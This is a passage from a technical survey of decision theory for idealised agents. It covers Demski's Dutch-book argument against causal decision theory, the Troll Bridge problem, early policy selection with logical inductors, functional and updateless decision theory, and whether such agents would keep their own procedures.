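The commenter Diffractor objected that the trick might not work elsewhere, because a bet can change which action is best. Suppose going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a cosmic ray that damages the agent subtracts another 1,000. The agent would go right only if a ray had hit it, so its conditional expectation for going right is −1,010, while its counterfactual expectation is about −10. To exploit this gap, a bookie might charge 1 for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right unharmed. But going right unharmed would then be worth 1, making it the best action, so going right would no longer be a sign of damage. Demski replied by reversing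 the order of the bets and shrinking their prices to around a millionth of a unit, so that they would not affect the choice.

His revised argument keeps that order. In Newcomb's problem with p at one half, the physical agent has a counterfactual expectation of 5 for one-boxing but a conditional expectation of 10. The bookie proceeds as follows:

1. Before the agent chooses, the bookie asks 1 for a bet that pays the agent's winnings minus 5 if it one-boxes. If it two-boxes, the bet is void.
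2. The agent uses its conditional expectation, because it is not yet choosing. The bet is worth half of 10 − 5, or 2.5, so the agent buys it.
3. As part of the choice, the bookie offers 0.5 to take the bet back.
4. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it one-boxes, it expects to win 5, so the bet is worth nothing. If it two-boxes, the bet is void.
5. The agent sells the bet whichever action it prefers, and it has lost 0.5.

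For any action *a*, the bet in line 2 is worth the probability of *a* times the gap between the two expectations. If this value is positive, the agent will take the bet at some price.

The argument therefore assumes that the action has a positive probability. If the physical agent one-boxes only 1% of the time, the bet is worth about 0.1, and if it is certain to two-box, the bet is worth nothing. Demski concedes that in the latter case the argument shows only that the expectations must agree about the action the agent takes, which the permissive axiom already requires. He answers that realistic agents can rarely calculate their choices before making them. A commenter raised a harder case, in which the action has positive probability only because the agent sometimes acts at random. The bet then gets its value from rounds in which chance picks the action and the agent doesn't sell, so there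 is no guaranteed loss. Demski replies that a decision theory should also recommend good choices to agents that act at random, and under CDT they should sell the bet whatever they do.

Another premise is that the agent uses one kind of expectation before the choice and another during it. Even if CDT is only a rule for choosing and leaves the agent's beliefs alone, it covers selling the bet, because the sale is part of the choice. One defense of the sale is that an agent considering an action has learned that it will take that action. Demski answers that the agent observes nothing new between the two offers, and that an agent that can foresee selling the bet in every case should not have bought it. The bookie has no inside information, because it needs only the two expectations and the probability of the action, all of which the agent knows.

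The argument also requires that owning the bet changes nothing else. A bet on one-boxing gives the agent a reason to one-box, so Demski makes the stakes small enough that they can't change a decision unless two actions are exactly tied. He admits this isn't completely convincing. The exception is awkward because an agent that is unsure what it will do often has options that are nearly tied. Demski also grants that different laws of probability might apply to things an agent controls, though he doesn't know what those laws would be.

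Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) present a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In one of their scenarios, CDT recommends a single choice that loses money on average, and they extend it to a Dutch book over time. Demski discussed the idea with Oesterheld while both were working on it.

Eisenstat came to accept Demski's argument. In 2019 Demski inferred from it that CDT should equal EDT, but he later drew the weaker conclusion that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree, which doesn't require the agent to calculate one from the other. In the dilemma against an exact copy, agreement favours cooperation, since the conditional expectations are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the two players' coins are independent and the agent knows its own habits, its conditional expectations favour defection, so agreement does too.

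### Equal in fact but calculated separately

The easiest way to make the two expectations agree is to use the same one for both purposes. The inferential theory does this, treating an action like any other new piece of information. Demski rejects the theory because it fails on Troll Bridge.

His proposal, restrictive counterfactual decision theory, keeps the permissive theory's separate counterfactuals but adds enough rules to make them approach the conditional expectations as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback. The rules must not force them to equal those expectations in every hypothetical case. In particular, a proof of X → Y must not be enough to establish cf(Y | X).

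As a proof of concept, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Suppose, inside the Löbian argument, that PA proves B. The conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual one stays at 10, so the agent crosses. Because it has not crossed for a bad reason, it gets 10. The Löbian proof therefore fails, so PA doesn't prove B and the conditional expectation stays at 10. The two expectations differ only under the supposition that PA proves B, so a bookie can't exploit the difference outside the proof.

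Demski gave this agent the right expectations, but in general he wants agents to learn them. If the two expectations for some action keep differing, the agent has a reason to try the action, because it would gain a lot by discovering that the conditional expectation was right. Demski expects a patient agent with no fear of irreversible harm to run such tests often enough to make the two expectations agree.

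Against a copy, the agent would try both moves, receive 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and settle on cooperation, provided that its learning rule does not shield the physical hypothesis from this evidence. The same would hold in repeated play against a FairBot with unlimited proof search. If the agent's program is deterministic and always halts, each of its moves can be proved in PA by tracing the program's steps, so FairBot matches them. In a one-shot game, the agent has no experience to learn from. It may prove that FairBot cooperates if it does, but this theory does not let such a theorem settle a counterfactual, so whether the agent cooperates depends on its starting beliefs. Letting counterfactuals differ from what the agent can prove blocks the proof at the bridge, but it also removes the guarantee of cooperation that a proof-based agent had in the dilemma.

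### Bets with a refund

More specifically, Demski suggests replacing shares in counterfactuals with bets that return the stake if the agent doesn't take the action. In Newcomb's problem, the logical trader bets at 5 that one-boxing pays more and at 6 that two-boxing pays less. Whichever action the agent takes, the trader gains 5 on the bet about that action and gets its stake back on the other. The gain comes at the physical trader's expense, so the market learns that one-boxing is better.

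The conditional bets in a standard logical inductor already work like this, but they also respond to proofs. To bet on Y given X, a trader buys a share in "X and Y" and bets on "not X" to offset its loss if X is false. The conditional probability is the ratio P(X and Y) / P(X). A proof of X → Y makes a share in "X and not Y" worthless, so the ratio goes to 1 whatever happened on earlier occasions. At the bridge, a proof of B would therefore override any number of safe crossings.

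Demski's alternative is a single contract that traders cannot split into such shares. Suppose the contract on "the bridge blows up, given that I cross" costs 0.05, and a trader who has seen a proof of B buys it. The trader gets the 0.05 back if the agent stays and loses it if the agent crosses safely. It profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up, so a proof of B alone earns it nothing, and the price can stay low.

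The price could then differ from the ratio even when crossing has a positive probability. Demski calls this radical. Philosophers have looked for other definitions of conditional probability when the condition has probability zero, which leaves the ratio undefined, but as far as he knows they accept the ratio in all other cases. A lasting difference would also allow another Dutch book, because a trader could build the ordinary conditional bet from shares and trade it against the contract. As with the two expectations, the difference would have to be limited to hypothetical cases.

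Refunds bring back the chicken rule, because if an agent is certain not to take an action, every bet on that action is refunded and the bet's price carries no information. Demski doesn't think this defeats the plan. Within PA, the agent may now have crossed either because of the chicken rule or because the contracts favoured crossing, which is a good reason. He believed that someone had worked out roughly this kind of contract for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct it, and the earlier version probably responded to proofs. In a later comment, he admitted that his own version sounds like "a huge hack".

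### The missing construction

Neither the contracts nor the extra axioms exist in a worked-out form, and Demski describes his post as a snapshot of unfinished work. One tempting shortcut fails. Suppose we wanted a sentence "X ⇒ Y" whose probability always equals the conditional probability of Y given X, whatever the agent learns. By the rules of probability,

P(X ⇒ Y) = P(X ⇒ Y | Y) · P(Y) + P(X ⇒ Y | not Y) · P(not Y).

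After learning Y, the agent gives Y probability 1 given X, so the first factor is 1. After learning that Y is false, it gives Y probability 0 given X, so the third factor is 0. The sum is therefore P(Y), which would mean that X is never evidence for or against anything. So in general, there is no counterfactual sentence whose probability always equals the conditional probability. Philosophers know the idea that there is one as Stalnaker's thesis, and Demski calls this argument against it pretty damning.

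A commenter objected that giving the agent a belief that crossing yields 10 does not amount to a theory of counterfactuals, since an agent that starts out believing crossing yields −10 never crosses and so never sees evidence against its belief. Demski conceded that his agent could fail at the bridge again if the starting wealth were distributed wrongly among the traders. He claims only that a rational agent may cross, not that every rational agent will. The value of information is less help here than in other problems because the explosion happens with the agent on the bridge, and an agent that fears an irreversible loss has good reason not to experiment.

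An agent can also get across the bridge if it follows logic loosely enough to disbelieve a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, because the Löbian argument then fails. Demski finds this unsatisfying because, as far as he knows, every reason to do with beliefs favours tying them more closely to logic, but doing so makes the agent's decision at the bridge worse.

Another commenter later claimed to have a fairly simple theory that does most of what Demski wanted. According to the commenter, the agent crosses the bridge, avoids the Dutch book, cooperates with itself, and defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot. The commenter also said at first that the agent one-boxes, but then said this depends on how the problem is set up. The comment gives no construction, and the commenter said the theory was not fully formalised and had no account of learning.

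### Trolls that inspect the counterfactuals

A troll could blow up the bridge whenever an agent crosses and its counterfactual expectation for crossing differs from its conditional one. This restores the Löbian proof. Given □B, the conditional expectation is −10, so an agent that crosses must have had a higher counterfactual expectation. Because the two differ, the bridge blows up, and B follows.

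Demski replies that such a troll punishes everyone who decides differently from EDT. Since EDT doesn't cross either, he thinks that obviously nobody should cross, and the sense of a dilemma disappears. Yet he had argued that a fair troll punishes what a theory's own supporters would call a bad reason, and his Dutch book treats a gap between the two expectations as a fault. A supporter of the restrictive theory can still say that looking best is a good reason to cross, but has to add that the gap is a fault only outside hypothetical cases.

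A commenter made a similar point about the original bridge. If an agent wants its counterfactuals to match reality and can prove that they don't, it seems to be crossing for a bad reason by its own standards. Demski answered that a counterfactual matches reality if it predicts the right result whenever the agent takes the action, and that it doesn't have to agree with everything the agent can prove about an action it never takes. Demski added that the agent never finds a proof of the explosion. This second answer works for the original troll but not for the troll that punishes the gap, because in that case PA does prove B.

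The troll could also target the system X that produces the counterfactuals. Suppose X has its own rules of inference, and the bridge blows up if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent. If X is enough like PA, one can repeat the Löbian proof inside X and conclude that crossing would yield a utility of −10. Demski's plan avoids this by making X very weak. He still called the objection a serious concern, because an inductor that starts with no logic could learn to trust something like PA and become vulnerable in the same way.

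### Kosoy's infra-Bayesian response

In the discussion under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Vanessa Kosoy asked why a Dutch book should count against an agent if nobody in its environment can make the trades that would exploit it. She would derive the rules for an agent's beliefs from how well they help it achieve its goals. Demski accepted this as a weakness of his approach, but argued that Dutch books often lead to principles that are attractive for other reasons.

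nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory as a theory of reinforcement learning for agents whose models need not include the true one. Such an agent uses partial hypotheses, such as "if I cross regularly, I get at least 8 on average", and plans for the worst case each one allows. The aim is to guarantee that if one of its hypotheses is true and the environment has no traps, a sufficiently patient agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis implies. The guarantee concerns the agent's results, so it does not depend on finding the correct counterfactuals first.

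Demski wrote that infra-Bayesian agents don't respect logic in the sense that Troll Bridge requires. Kosoy asked for a specific problem in which this would make them fail. Demski had none, and he did not want to call an agent defective for not respecting logic. He thought it quite plausible that such agents would handle the bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that failed there. He objected that their success would not explain what correct reasoning at the bridge looks like. A capable learner presumably learns to use logic internally, but a guarantee about its results doesn't explain how that reasoning gets past the Löbian proof. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian form of modal logic, but she did not know what the result would be.

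## Choosing a policy or a program instead of an action

An agent can also keep its usual way of forming expectations but decide from a different standpoint. At the bridge, the trouble starts when the agent finds the proof that crossing yields −10. If it had already decided what to do, the proof would not have affected its choice. Some proposals based on this idea have the agent choose a policy, a rule that fixes an action for everything it might later see or prove. Others have it consider what would happen if its program, or the function its program computes, were different.

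### Deciding as if the coin had not landed

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains the motive with Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so EDT and CDT agents refuse. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An updateless decision theory (UDT) agent pays because it still weighs its options with the probabilities it had at the start, even though it knows how the coin landed.

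Wei Dai proposed two versions of the theory. In UDT 1.0, an agent that observes o takes the action a with the highest value of

E(U | I respond to o with a),

where E is the expectation under its original beliefs. In UDT 1.1, it finds the policy π with the highest value of

E(U | my policy is π)

and does whatever π prescribes for o. The versions differ when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory in between and tells it which try it is on. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects to press red on the other try will press red on this one, for a likely $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and presses green both times.

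Neither version helps at the bridge if the agent's original beliefs respect logic, because those beliefs already include every theorem. With a chicken rule, the Löbian argument then applies to UDT just as it did to the EDT agent, so even before it observes anything, the agent expects an explosion if it crosses. To avoid this, the agent would also have to be updateless about logic, treating the proof as it treats the coin.

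### A young market picks the policy

An agent that uses a logical inductor does not know every theorem at the start, so it has an earlier standpoint to return to. Demski used this in 2017 to define early policy selection. For problem number n, choose a day m = f(n) much smaller than n, and proceed as follows:

```
run the inductor to day m
with a small probability: pick a policy at random
otherwise: pick the policy p with the highest E_m(U | policy = p)
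run the inductor on to day n
give the day-n prices to the chosen policy and do what it outputs
```

If f(n) is log₂ n, an agent facing problem 1,048,576 picks its policy using the prices of day 20 and can carry it out using the prices of day 1,048,576. The policy may ignore the later prices ("always cross") or rely on them completely ("take the action that looks best on day n"). On day 20 the market may not yet trade sentences about a number as large as n, so the expectation is about an unspecified problem x with f(x) = m, and the policy can look up facts about the real n later.

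Choosing a policy early works well against a predictor weaker than the agent. In Newcomb's problem, LIEDT took both boxes because it could look up the prediction before acting. Suppose instead that the predictor runs its inductor only to some day between f(n) and n, and fills the closed box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box. On day f(n), the agent can't yet calculate the prediction, but the predictor will be able to calculate which policy the agent picked. One-boxing therefore earns close to 10 and two-boxing close to 1, so the agent learns to pick one-boxing. It still one-boxes even though, by day n, it can work out exactly what the box contains.

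Demski had no proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but he found one outcome plausible. It involves a policy he calls NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly above the one the day-n market assigns to the opponent cooperating. If two NicerBots each add 0.01 and start from 50%, they move to 51%, then 52%, and so on until both always cooperate. They are not in equilibrium, because a player who cooperates 99% of the time against NicerBot still faces certain cooperation and, with the payoffs used here, averages 2.01 instead of 2. Demski thought real players might fluctuate around NicerBot's policy.

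Selecting a policy early also makes it easier for FairBot to prove what the agent will do. This follows from the definition, though Demski does not discuss it. If the day-20 market picks the policy "always cooperate", a proof of the agent's move needs to trace only 20 days of the inductor's work instead of all n. A FairBot with a search limit large enough for that proof will cooperate. It will also respond to randomly picked policies, because the random choice is pseudorandom and settled on day 20. The agent then learns from its experiments that cooperative policies earn 2 and uncooperative ones earn 1, which it could not learn from ordinary exploration.

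Demski is fairly sure that early selection fails in Troll Bridge. His Löbian argument, which Christiano doubted, is about what the market has proved by day f(n). Once that market has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, the agent chooses a policy of not crossing. A slow f only delays this, because any f that keeps growing eventually reaches the day of the proof.

The delay can be very long. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof turns up on day 1,000 and f(n) is log₂ n. The agent then picks its policy without the proof in every problem up to number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more problems than anyone will ever pose. But the policy in those problems comes from a market less than 1,000 days old, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the market will learn to cooperate with FairBot before it finds the proof. If the market takes 500 days to find the short argument for cooperating, or to gather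 the experience that could replace it, the agent can do well on both tests between problems 2⁵⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If it takes 2,000 days, the agent can't do well on both tests at any problem number.

Demski calls the method a dirty trick because everything depends on f and he has no principle for choosing it. The same conflict appears in a version of counterfactual mugging where Omega replaces the coin with the result of a long calculation. The agent pays only if the market cannot finish the calculation by day f(n). A slower-growing f makes the agent pay in more cases but act on cruder beliefs.

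Richard Ngo asked why an even earlier market, that of day f(f(n)), shouldn't determine how to use the market of day f(n). Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on the subject, answered that extra levels give more protection against learning too much but also give more power to a selector that has very little information. He thought no general solution exists, because acting before the market has settled means acting on too little information, and an agent can't tell which information to leave out without first thinking about it. In his view, a designer can therefore only look for a rule that suits the problems the agent is likely to meet.

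Early selection does suggest where counterfactuals come from. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and see how each one fares, but an agent inside the problem can't, because its code already fixes what it will do. Demski suggests that returning to an early market restores most of the outsider's view, since the agent's policy is still uncertain at that stage. Each stage of thinking gives a different answer to "what would happen if", and he does not think there is a single correct one.

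### Telling the agent to stop

A simpler way to avoid acting on the proof is not to finish it. The commenter who wanted the agent to stop thinking and cross later suggested giving it a special action, "stop thinking about this", which it would consider every so often using ordinary EDT. The agent would drop any line of thought that it noticed was likely to end badly. If it noticed too late, it could restore its earlier beliefs, mark the line of thought as forbidden, and think about something else.

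Demski answered that this assumes a solution to logical updatelessness, the problem of using reasoning exactly as far as it helps. An agent that wrongly concludes that a line of thought is harmful will stop pursuing it, so it cannot discover the mistake. Such mistakes are likely because the agent has to decide so early. He described the proposal as a partly updateless theory, which makes it similar to early policy selection, with the same difficulty about timing.

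He thought restoring earlier beliefs was worse. An agent that fully returns to its earlier state will go through the same reasoning again. If it keeps a note that a line of reasoning is forbidden, it may work out the conclusion from the note. His example is an Omega that rewards one action and punishes every other, but only if the agent has at some point realised that Omega does this. An agent that realises this and then erases the thought no longer knows which action to take, and Omega punishes it anyway.

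This reply does not answer one of the commenter's arguments. The Löbian proof assumes that an agent with a proof of the explosion would cross only for a bad reason. An agent built to ignore such proofs might cross because it had ignored one, which is a good reason by its own standards. The usual proof would then fail, though the commenter wasn't sure whether some longer proof would work against this agent. Ignoring such proofs could also prevent the agent from cooperating with FairBot, if its rule for recognising dangerous proofs about itself also excluded the Löbian argument that cooperating leads to a better outcome, which begins in the same way.

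### If the function had a different output

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) is the best-known proposal that replaces the action with something more general. To evaluate an action a, an FDT agent supposes that FDT, viewed as a mathematical function from decision problems to actions, outputs a for this problem, rather than supposing that the agent takes a. It then works out what else would be different.

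The standard illustration is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who know they reason in the same way. In the version that *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces from Yudkowsky and Soares, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both twins do whatever their shared decision function outputs, so the FDT agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates, without treating its own action as evidence.

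The function has only one output for each problem, so to consider any other action, the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they give no method for working out what would follow from such a supposition, and notes that they list this as the theory's main open question. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT worked the same way, every outcome would follow from any output the function does not have.

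More selective supposition has problems too. An agent that supposes a false output presumably still gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the output is false, so the agent's beliefs violate the laws of probability. It is also unclear which of FDT's other outputs to hold fixed. If they can change too, the agent might choose an action in one problem because of what a similar choice would achieve in another.

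Schwarz gives an example of how much this change can affect a decision. A man wonders whether to have a child. He knows that it would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. Under FDT, he has the child, and his life is worse than that of a CDT agent in the same position.

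Donald Hobson asked how to limit what else changes when an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma supposes that it defects. The agent could suppose that only its exact copies defect as well, or that everyone who reasons roughly as it does also defects. He wondered whether the supposition should reach back to early humans, who might have betrayed each other and died out. He complained that the examples he had seen contained only perfect copies of the agent and things with no resemblance to it, so they gave no guidance about anything in between.

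FDT therefore has no definite answer at the bridge unless we specify what to hold fixed. If the agent supposes that its function outputs "cross" and holds the consistency of PA fixed, it expects 10 and crosses. If it accepts everything PA can prove from the supposition, it expects −10 and doesn't cross, like the proof-based agent.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a 2022 post, argues that even cooperation between twins is fragile. No real agent can compute the ideal function, so each would use an approximation suited to its own computing power, and two such agents would run different functions. When one agent supposes a different output for its own function, the other's output doesn't change, so defecting looks better whatever the other does.

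The agents might happen to use the same approximation. With the payoffs used here, defecting adds 1 and the other player's cooperation adds 2, so an FDT agent would need to think this more than 50% likely in order to cooperate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, defecting adds only $1,000 and the other player's cooperation adds $1,000,000, so any probability above 0.1% would be enough. According to the post, even a small probability is too much to hope for, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate the function, and even the slightest difference makes two approximations distinct.

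The post also considers agents that only pretend to run the ideal function. Each would expect the other to pretend too, and so to cooperate. But the ideal function does not depend on what a pretender does, so each agent would conclude that it could safely defect, and both would defect. One commenter thought the argument gave the diagrams too much weight, because a graph of functions is a practical tool that an agent can draw in whatever way predicts best.

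The post's remedy is to keep the agent updateless but score policies by conditional probability. Two different approximations can still be strongly correlated, which is enough for cooperation. But this scoring brings back the kind of expectation that the Löbian proof exploits. The post acknowledges that people usually take the causal version to give the right answer at the bridge, but says it is unclear what to conclude from that problem. An agent built on conditional probabilities cooperates with a realistic twin but is exposed to the troll. An agent built on FDT's suppositions can cross the bridge but defects against the twin.

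Different observations can separate agents too. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an FDT agent only imagines changing what FDT advises for agents with the same priors and the same history of observations. A twin assigned the other role has observed something different, so the agent does not imagine the twin's advice changing. Before learning its role, an agent could commit to "cooperate in either role", which covers both twins. UDT 1.1 has the same advantage over UDT 1.0 in the example with the two buttons.

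Schwarz wants to keep CDT and get cooperation by changing what the agent cares about. If each twin valued the other's payoff as much as its own, a cooperator in this game would get 4 if the other cooperated and 3 if the other defected, while a defector would get 3 or 2. Cooperating is then better in both cases, so a CDT agent cooperates without following any logical link. This works for people or programs designed to care about each other, but it doesn't tell a selfish agent what to do against FairBot.

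### If the agent had different source code

Schwarz also wondered why FDT has to suppose something impossible. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses action *a*, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents exist. Jessica Taylor developed a similar idea, policy-dependent source code, in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*.

Taylor's example is a robot that reads its own source code, which she labels "A", and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and confirms that A outputs X. If it then asks what would have happened had it taken Y, it seems to need a world in which A outputs Y, and there is no such world. Taylor thinks the question contains a mistake, because a robot that took Y would have had a different program, say "B", and so wouldn't have read "A". What an agent learns about its code depends on its whole policy, including what it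 does after reading the code.

Taylor's view removes the need for a chicken rule. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem relies on this particular program not taking the ten. An agent that accepts Taylor's view reasons that if it took the ten, it would be running some other program. The proof does not apply to that other program, so the agent can still conclude that a program that takes the ten gets 10.

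The agent then has to decide which other program to imagine. One commenter suggested making the smallest possible change, which gives a program A′ that is identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. This works in the first version of Troll Bridge. If PA is consistent, every program that crosses gets 10, whatever its reasons for crossing, so an agent that trusts PA and imagines itself as A′ will cross. But Taylor concedes that whether Troll Bridge is a problem for her view depends on how the agent makes the change. Many ways of doing it, such as adding special cases to the code, are "stupid", and a troll that reads code could punish a program for containing a special case.

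Her view also seems to favour cooperation with FairBot, although this depends on the programs the agent imagines. If they are short enough for FairBot to analyse, the cooperative ones get 2 and the others get 1. But FairBot will read the agent's real program, and it has to be able to prove that this program cooperates. Against an exact copy, the agent's choice depends on where the imagined change begins. Taylor says that an agent with different code should expect its programmers to have written something different. If the same programmers wrote the copy, its code changes too, and the two stay linked. If the agent imagines only its own program being replaced by A′, the copy stays the same and the agent defects.

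A critic in the discussion worried about changes that reach back this far. Suppose an agent has chosen many times between going left, which always gives a higher reward, and going right. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world that would have produced a program that goes right despite all this experience, and such a world may be very unlike the real one. The critic imagined a series of programs that each go right only occasionally, after a fixed number of turns. If one in ten of them ran in a world with enormous rewards, then by about the tenth program the agent would find one worth imitating, and it would keep going right in order to be that program.

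Taylor replied that the alternative is even stranger, because it requires a program that maximises utility correctly and still goes right. She agreed that the example resembles the smoking lesion and that her view would have much in common with EDT. The lucky program also involves inferring from an action what kind of agent would take it, which is the inference that caused the trouble at the bridge. Taylor does not claim to have a finished theory, but she argues that nothing seems to rule one out, whereas a theory of logically impossible worlds is bound to run into contradictions eventually.

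### Which of an agent's past selves should decide?

Choosing a complete policy in advance also takes too much computation. Suppose that at each of ten steps, an agent chooses between two actions and then makes one of two observations. It can face 1,023 different situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. In 2024 Diffractor proposed an approximation called UDT1.01 that takes less computation. Like UDT 1.0, it chooses one action at a time and can end up with a policy that is not the best overall.

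UDT1.01 splits the value of an action into parts:

- causal effects, on what happens afterwards,
- retrocausal effects, on what has already happened because something predicted the action, as in Newcomb's problem, and
- acausal effects, on situations that did not come about, as when Omega's coin could have landed tails.

A correction covers cases where an earlier self expected the later one to judge badly. For each kind of effect, the agent relies on the latest version of itself that could still have made a useful commitment. For causal effects, it uses its present beliefs. For retrocausal effects, it uses the beliefs of the past self that the prediction affected. For acausal effects, it uses the beliefs of the last self that didn't know which way things would go. In the ten-step example, the agent has to track a few thousand numbers instead of comparing all the policies.

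If predictors are rare and have little influence on the outcome, causal effects will usually determine the best choice, and the agent can drop the other terms, but it can't do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used here, cooperating causally lowers the agent's payoff by 1. If its cooperation also raises the probability that the other player cooperates by p, the agent gains 2p in expectation, so the retrocausal term outweighs the causal one when p is above one half. Against a FairBot that can analyse the agent's program, p is 1, so the agent should cooperate, provided that the past self it consults already knew how FairBot works.

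Applying the same split to the bridge does not protect the agent. The explosion comes after the crossing, so it counts as a causal effect, and the agent judges it by its present beliefs. If those include the theorem that crossing yields −10, it does not cross. The correction for bad judgement might help if an earlier self could foresee the later self's mistake. But the earlier self would have to expect the proof without being convinced by it, and an agent that expects to find a valid proof of something normally has reason to believe it already.

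Diffractor also gives an argument for thinking longer. An agent that decides later can pick the action that looks best then, which on average does at least as well as any action it could commit to now. The argument assumes that committing early brings no advantage of its own, and that the later estimates are not predictably wrong. The first assumption fails against a simple opponent that notices present commitments but can't predict future choices. Troll Bridge puts the second in doubt, because there the agent's later estimate of crossing makes it miss the prize. Diffractor had not managed to run UDT1.01 on a logical inductor, so these consequences for agents that are uncertain about logic remain untested.

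### Would the agent keep its own procedure?

A main argument for choosing policies is that an agent which does so should have no reason to modify itself. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would modify itself to take one box, if it could do so before the prediction. Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. They prove that UDT agents trust themselves under certain conditions.

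A UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite its own code, provided only that payoffs depend on what an agent does and not on how it comes to do it. For any policy that involves rewriting the code, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting, by acting from the start as the rewritten agent would. By assumption, the two policies are worth the same.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because UDT 1.1 decides everything in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. UDT 1.0 must trust such decisions, and they prove a similar theorem for it under stronger assumptions. These include that the agent has no coordination problems of the two-button kind, and that it knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to a chess player who knows the value of her next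 move but not the move.

The theorem's assumption about payoffs fails in the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge. The troll spares an agent that crosses because crossing looks best but punishes one that crosses because of its chicken rule, so two agents can do the same thing and get different payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the assumption holds against a FairBot with an unlimited proof search if the programs it faces are deterministic and always halt, because FairBot matches their moves. It fails if FairBot's search is limited. Of two programs that both cooperate, one may get 2 because it is simple enough for FairBot to analyse, while the other gets 0 because it is too long.

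In the original Troll Bridge problem, where the troll responds to the inconsistency of PA, the assumption can hold, and the agent may then be stable without doing well. If it accepts the theorem that crossing yields −10, it expects −10 from any policy that ends in a crossing, including one in which it first rewrites itself. It therefore has no reason to rewrite itself, and it misses the 10 it could get by crossing.

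These theorems also assume more logical knowledge than a real agent has. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that followed them faithfully would make commitments at random. They want an agent that acts on later knowledge unless it has a good reason not to. Their example is a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, in which Omega first lets the agent watch some practice flips. If Omega's prediction takes into account what the agent saw, the agent should estimate the bias and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice flips and pay.

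Extending this to proofs requires a precise notion of what an agent observes when it thinks. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation. An ordinary logical inductor can't handle this, because a sentence that lists all of its current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to. Eisenstat has an unpublished modification that deals with the length. Demski and colleagues conjecture that with a few more coherence rules, the modified inductor would support a version of UDT 1.0 that trusts itself. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced an updateless agent of this kind, but they now describe it as not a very good one.
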